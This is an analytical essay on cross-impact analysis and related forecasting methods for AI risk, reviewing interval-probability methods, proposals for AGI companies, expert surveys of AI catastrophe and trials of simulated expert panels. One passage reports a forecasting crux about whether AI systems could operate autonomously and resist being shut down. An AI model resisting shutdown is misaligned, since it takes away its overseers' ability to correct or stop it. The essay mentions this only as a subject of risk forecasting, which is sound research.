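Salo and colleagues returned to probabilities mainly because such bounds were lacking. The overall chance of harm is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the chance of harm if it occurs. Leaving out scenarios can only lower the sum, unless the analyst compensates elsewhere. An analysis that keeps just a few consistent scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

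Their method keeps every scenario and lets experts answer with ranges. Each answer rules out some of the possible sets of scenario probabilities. The program then searches the remaining sets for the lowest and highest overall risk. It can work with an incomplete matrix, but missing answers leave the range wider. The system counts as safe if the highest risk is tolerable and unsafe if even the lowest is intolerable. Otherwise, the analysts need more information.

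For events 1 and 2, the initial probabilities alone allow the chance of both happening to be anything from 0 to 0.25. The conflicting cells in Gordon's matrix imply that one event makes the other either 1.25 or 2.4 times as likely. An expert who is unsure which figure is right can give both as the ends of a range, which puts the chance of both events between 0.125 and 0.24. This range keeps the disagreement visible, whereas SMIC would replace it with a midpoint.

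Ranges can still conflict if the analysts don't calculate the possible answers before each question. The expert can then widen the newest answer, or the analysts can drop it. The analysts could also search for the largest group of answers that fit together, but this takes much more computation, and someone still has to choose which answers to drop. Dropping the newest answer is simpler, though it favours earlier answers only because they came first.

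Salo and colleagues demonstrated the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors and 1,152 scenarios. The highest possible chance that radiation would exceed a safety threshold was 0.576 when they used only the probabilities of the individual factors' states. Adding ranges for the linked pairs of factors lowered it to 0.571. It fell to 0.427 only when they also assumed that six of the factors were almost independent of one another.

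The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the site's safety, and the inputs came from an existing model, so the exercise didn't test whether experts could supply them. But it shows how much can depend on pairs that seem unrelated. Most of the reduction came from assuming that those six factors would not tend to go wrong together, and if that assumption is wrong, it could hide a serious risk.

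Roponen and Salo's *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* presents a later version that calculates one probability for each scenario even when some answers conflict. They used it to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces. A single probability is easier to use in further calculations, but it no longer shows how wide a range the experts' answers allowed.

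Roponen and Salo note that knowing one event occurs can raise the probability of another, even an earlier one. The symmetric answers that both versions use can therefore be coherent without showing what would happen if a government or company caused one of the events.

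## What has been proposed and done for AI risk

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggested cross-impact analysis for decisions such as whether to release a model, where an AGI company needs to know what its own action would cause. They started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists risk assessment techniques, and looked for others in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten from more than 100 techniques, favouring those that deal with interactions between events, combine the views of different people and give some idea of the future.

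Cross-impact analysis does all three, but Koessler and Schuett gave it the weakest of their three grades, "encouraged". They gave the Delphi technique, from which it grew, the strongest, "strongly recommended". For Delphi, they cited research showing that it usually beats both unstructured discussion and the average of individual judgements on near-term forecasts. They also cited a 30-year study of the American mental health profession, in which the participants were right about 14 of 18 scenarios. They found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, and offered only a theoretical argument that it might improve forecasts by making them consistent and forcing experts to consider how events affect each other.

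Koessler and Schuett's main example concerns competition between AI companies. A company planning its strategy would list events such as a rival's release of a new model, a funding round at another company and the founding of a new one. Once experts had filled in the matrix, the company could test how releasing its own model would change the probabilities of the other events. Koessler and Schuett advise starting with the company's own experts and existing software, and bringing in outsiders if the first attempt proves useful. They also recommend asking for probabilities instead of scores on a scale, which lets the company check the answers for coherence.

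However, they describe cross-impact analysis as a way to establish correlations, and correlations can't show what effect a release would have. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a much better chip goes on sale this year. If it does, the company and its rival each have an 80% chance of releasing a model. If it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Neither company's decision affects the other's. An expert who knows all this would correctly say that the rival has a 68% chance of releasing a model if the company releases one, and a 32% chance if it doesn't. A manager could easily conclude that holding the model back would roughly halve the risk of a rival release, when it would make no difference.

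The company therefore needs causal judgements, as in any policy test. OpenAI obtained one before it launched GPT-4. According to Koessler and Schuett, professional forecasters advising OpenAI predicted that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure.

### Rare disasters in a simulation

Koessler and Schuett also warn that Monte Carlo simulation concentrates on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. Yet their own selection rules were meant to exclude techniques that neglect unlikely disasters. The severity of the problem depends partly on how many times the simulation is run.

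Gordon and Hayward used a thousand plays. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in each play, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it never happens in a thousand plays, and the study would then estimate the risk as zero. In 100,000 plays, the catastrophe would happen about 100 times, usually between 80 and 120. A modern computer can run that many plays in minutes.

The analyst still has to look for those hundred cases. They won't appear in a list of the most frequent scenarios, because with forty events in the set, hardly any two of the cases will be alike. It makes more sense to count every play that contains the catastrophe, whatever else happens in it.

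Running the cross-impact simulation more times reduces sampling error but can't correct errors in the experts' estimates. For AI, those errors matter far more than sampling error, because well-informed people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten.

### An example that isn't one

Koessler and Schuett cite *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) as an application of the method to AI. The study, by researchers connected with the US National Intelligence University, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the region that leads it. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions. The paper gives the total as 47, but its table lists 46. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked AI researchers and risk specialists how likely each condition was and how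 much it would affect society and security. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact.

From the answers they developed four futures:

- AI progresses slowly and spreads widely while countries turn inward.
- Progress is faster, and power moves from governments to technology companies.
- Many modest AI systems form networks that people struggle to control.
- A sudden leap takes place outside the West during an arms race.

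None of these futures is based on cross-impact judgements. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate every condition independently, so nobody estimated, for example, how an arms race would change the chance of a sudden leap. To score a pair of conditions, they averaged the two separate ratings. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a "competitive takeoff", in which companies and governments race for rapid progress, had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. But the chance of both happening can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, which is 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be 0.28.

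The ratings also differ from probabilities in another way. Those for advanced AI arriving within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and after more than 40 years add up to 1.51, though at most one of the three can be true. Kilian and colleagues presented the survey to respondents as a ranking exercise, and it is still a useful record of what specialists found likely or worrying. It is much less informative about which developments belong together. An algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, so two conditions could be placed in the same future because respondents found them about equally likely and equally serious, whether or not one would lead to the other.

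The study also reports correlations between conditions, but they are based on the same separate ratings. Someone who worries about AI in general may give high ratings to both an arms race and power-seeking AI without believing that either makes the other more likely.

Kilian and colleagues call their method general morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of each factor and discard combinations of states that contradict each other. Their paper doesn't use the term "cross-impact", but one step is called "cross-consistency assessment", which may be why people have confused the method with cross-impact analysis.

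### Forecasts that depend on other events

Some surveys of AI risk ask for conditional probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The tournament had no conditional questions about AI and extinction, but a survey afterwards did. Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Their median forecast of extinction by that date if AGI arrived by 2070 was 1%. The AI experts' figures were 2% and 6%.

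The comparison is imperfect because the first question covered only extinction caused by AI (or a fall in population below 5,000), while the second covered extinction from any cause. If the questions had matched, the limits on conditional probabilities would have implied that the experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than a third, because a higher chance would be inconsistent with an overall risk of 2% and a risk of 6% given AGI.

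Experts now seem to think AGI is more likely than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it arrives, a 75% chance of coming by 2065. Together these imply a roughly 60% chance by 2065. The panel and the definition of AGI are different, but the change shows why it is risky to combine an old conditional forecast with a new forecast of the condition, since the conditional forecast may need revising too.

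The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions resolved by mid-2025, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe.

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the median concerned participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

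A crux works much like one cell of a cross-impact matrix. In an illustration from the study, a concerned participant starts with a 25% risk of catastrophe and considers an event with a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The judgements are coherent because the average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the original 25%.

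One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A matrix of near-term events would therefore have left most of the disagreement unresolved. A crux also shows what people would learn from an event but not what the event would cause.

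*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents gave forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The survey defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

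| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts show how several outcomes depend on one factor, the speed of progress. A cross-impact study would also examine how the outcomes depend on each other. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If so, a smaller disaster would make the larger one less likely, although it could also be a sign that safeguards were failing.

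### What AI risk modellers use instead

Some lists of methods for AI risk include cross-impact analysis, but there is little sign of its use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives it a short entry. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) considers it among other foresight methods and excludes it, while keeping Delphi. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that structured analytical techniques are common in other fields but not yet widely used in AI risk assessment. Searches of the research literature found no AGI company that reports using cross-impact analysis, though companies might use it privately or mention it in their own safety documents.

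Researchers who want numerical estimates of AI risk usually model one kind of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which modellers write a scenario and break it into quantities that experts can estimate in a Delphi study. The experts repeat their estimates for about five levels of AI capability. Each level is represented by a test problem, and the experts imagine an AI that can solve problems up to that difficulty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Their experts estimated, among other things, the number of attackers, how many attacks each would attempt and how much victims would pay.

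Such a model needs fewer judgements than a matrix with the same number of entries, because the scenario determines which quantities affect which others. It also specifies the order of events, which a cross-impact matrix leaves open. However, the experts don't consider influences outside the scenario. If large ransoms attracted new criminals, for example, the modellers would have to think of that link themselves, whereas someone filling in a matrix would reach it by going through every pair.

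### Simulated experts

The labour of going through every pair may matter less if AI can do it. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who filled in a cross-impact balance matrix on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes 1,890 influence scores. They argued over each item and then had to agree on an answer.

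They also gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5. These ratings set how much the simulation varied the scores between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, let a reader trace each decision. But Ross and Ross didn't compare the matrix with one from human experts. Since the same model supplied the factors, the scores and the confidence ratings, a blind spot in the model could affect all three.

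Other researchers have compared simulated experts with people, though on separate estimates, not a whole matrix. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran panels of five simulated experts on several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. They first had the panels predict an AI agent's scores on hacking tests from other agents' results. The panels using these two models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the test.

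Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel came within 5 points of one of the human panels, and Claude's within 12.8. The agreement was weaker on forecasts of sea-level rise. Both models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would contribute by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. Across the three studies, simulated and human panels agreed best near known starting points and less on long extrapolations, which forecasts of AI catastrophe also require.

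In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give the attackers $550,000. The simulated experts were supposed to estimate the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five on each panel mistakenly started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Once Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Participants in cross-impact studies in the 1970s had similar trouble with conditional questions, of which a matrix contains dozens or hundreds.

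Agreement within a simulated panel is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After the panels exchanged views, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4 points. Five experts played by one model may therefore reach a consensus that a different model wouldn't share. Ross and Ross mention that several models could play the experts instead.

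Barrett and colleagues likewise found that simulated experts varied less than human ones. The simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative humans, so they might understate the total risk. But in Lorenz and Fritz's study, Claude's malware estimates were higher than the human ones, which suggests that the direction of the error depends on the model and the question.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop held by researchers in the field. It still ranks human specialists as the most valid source of estimates, though a scarce one. It treats simulated experts as a possible replacement or supplement, and calls their calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved problem. Disagreement between human experts makes this harder because it leaves no firm standard for comparison. For a cross-impact matrix of probabilities, researchers could ask a simulated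 panel for both conditional probabilities for every pair of events and count how often the answers break Bayes' rule. This test is useful because it needs neither human experts nor known outcomes.
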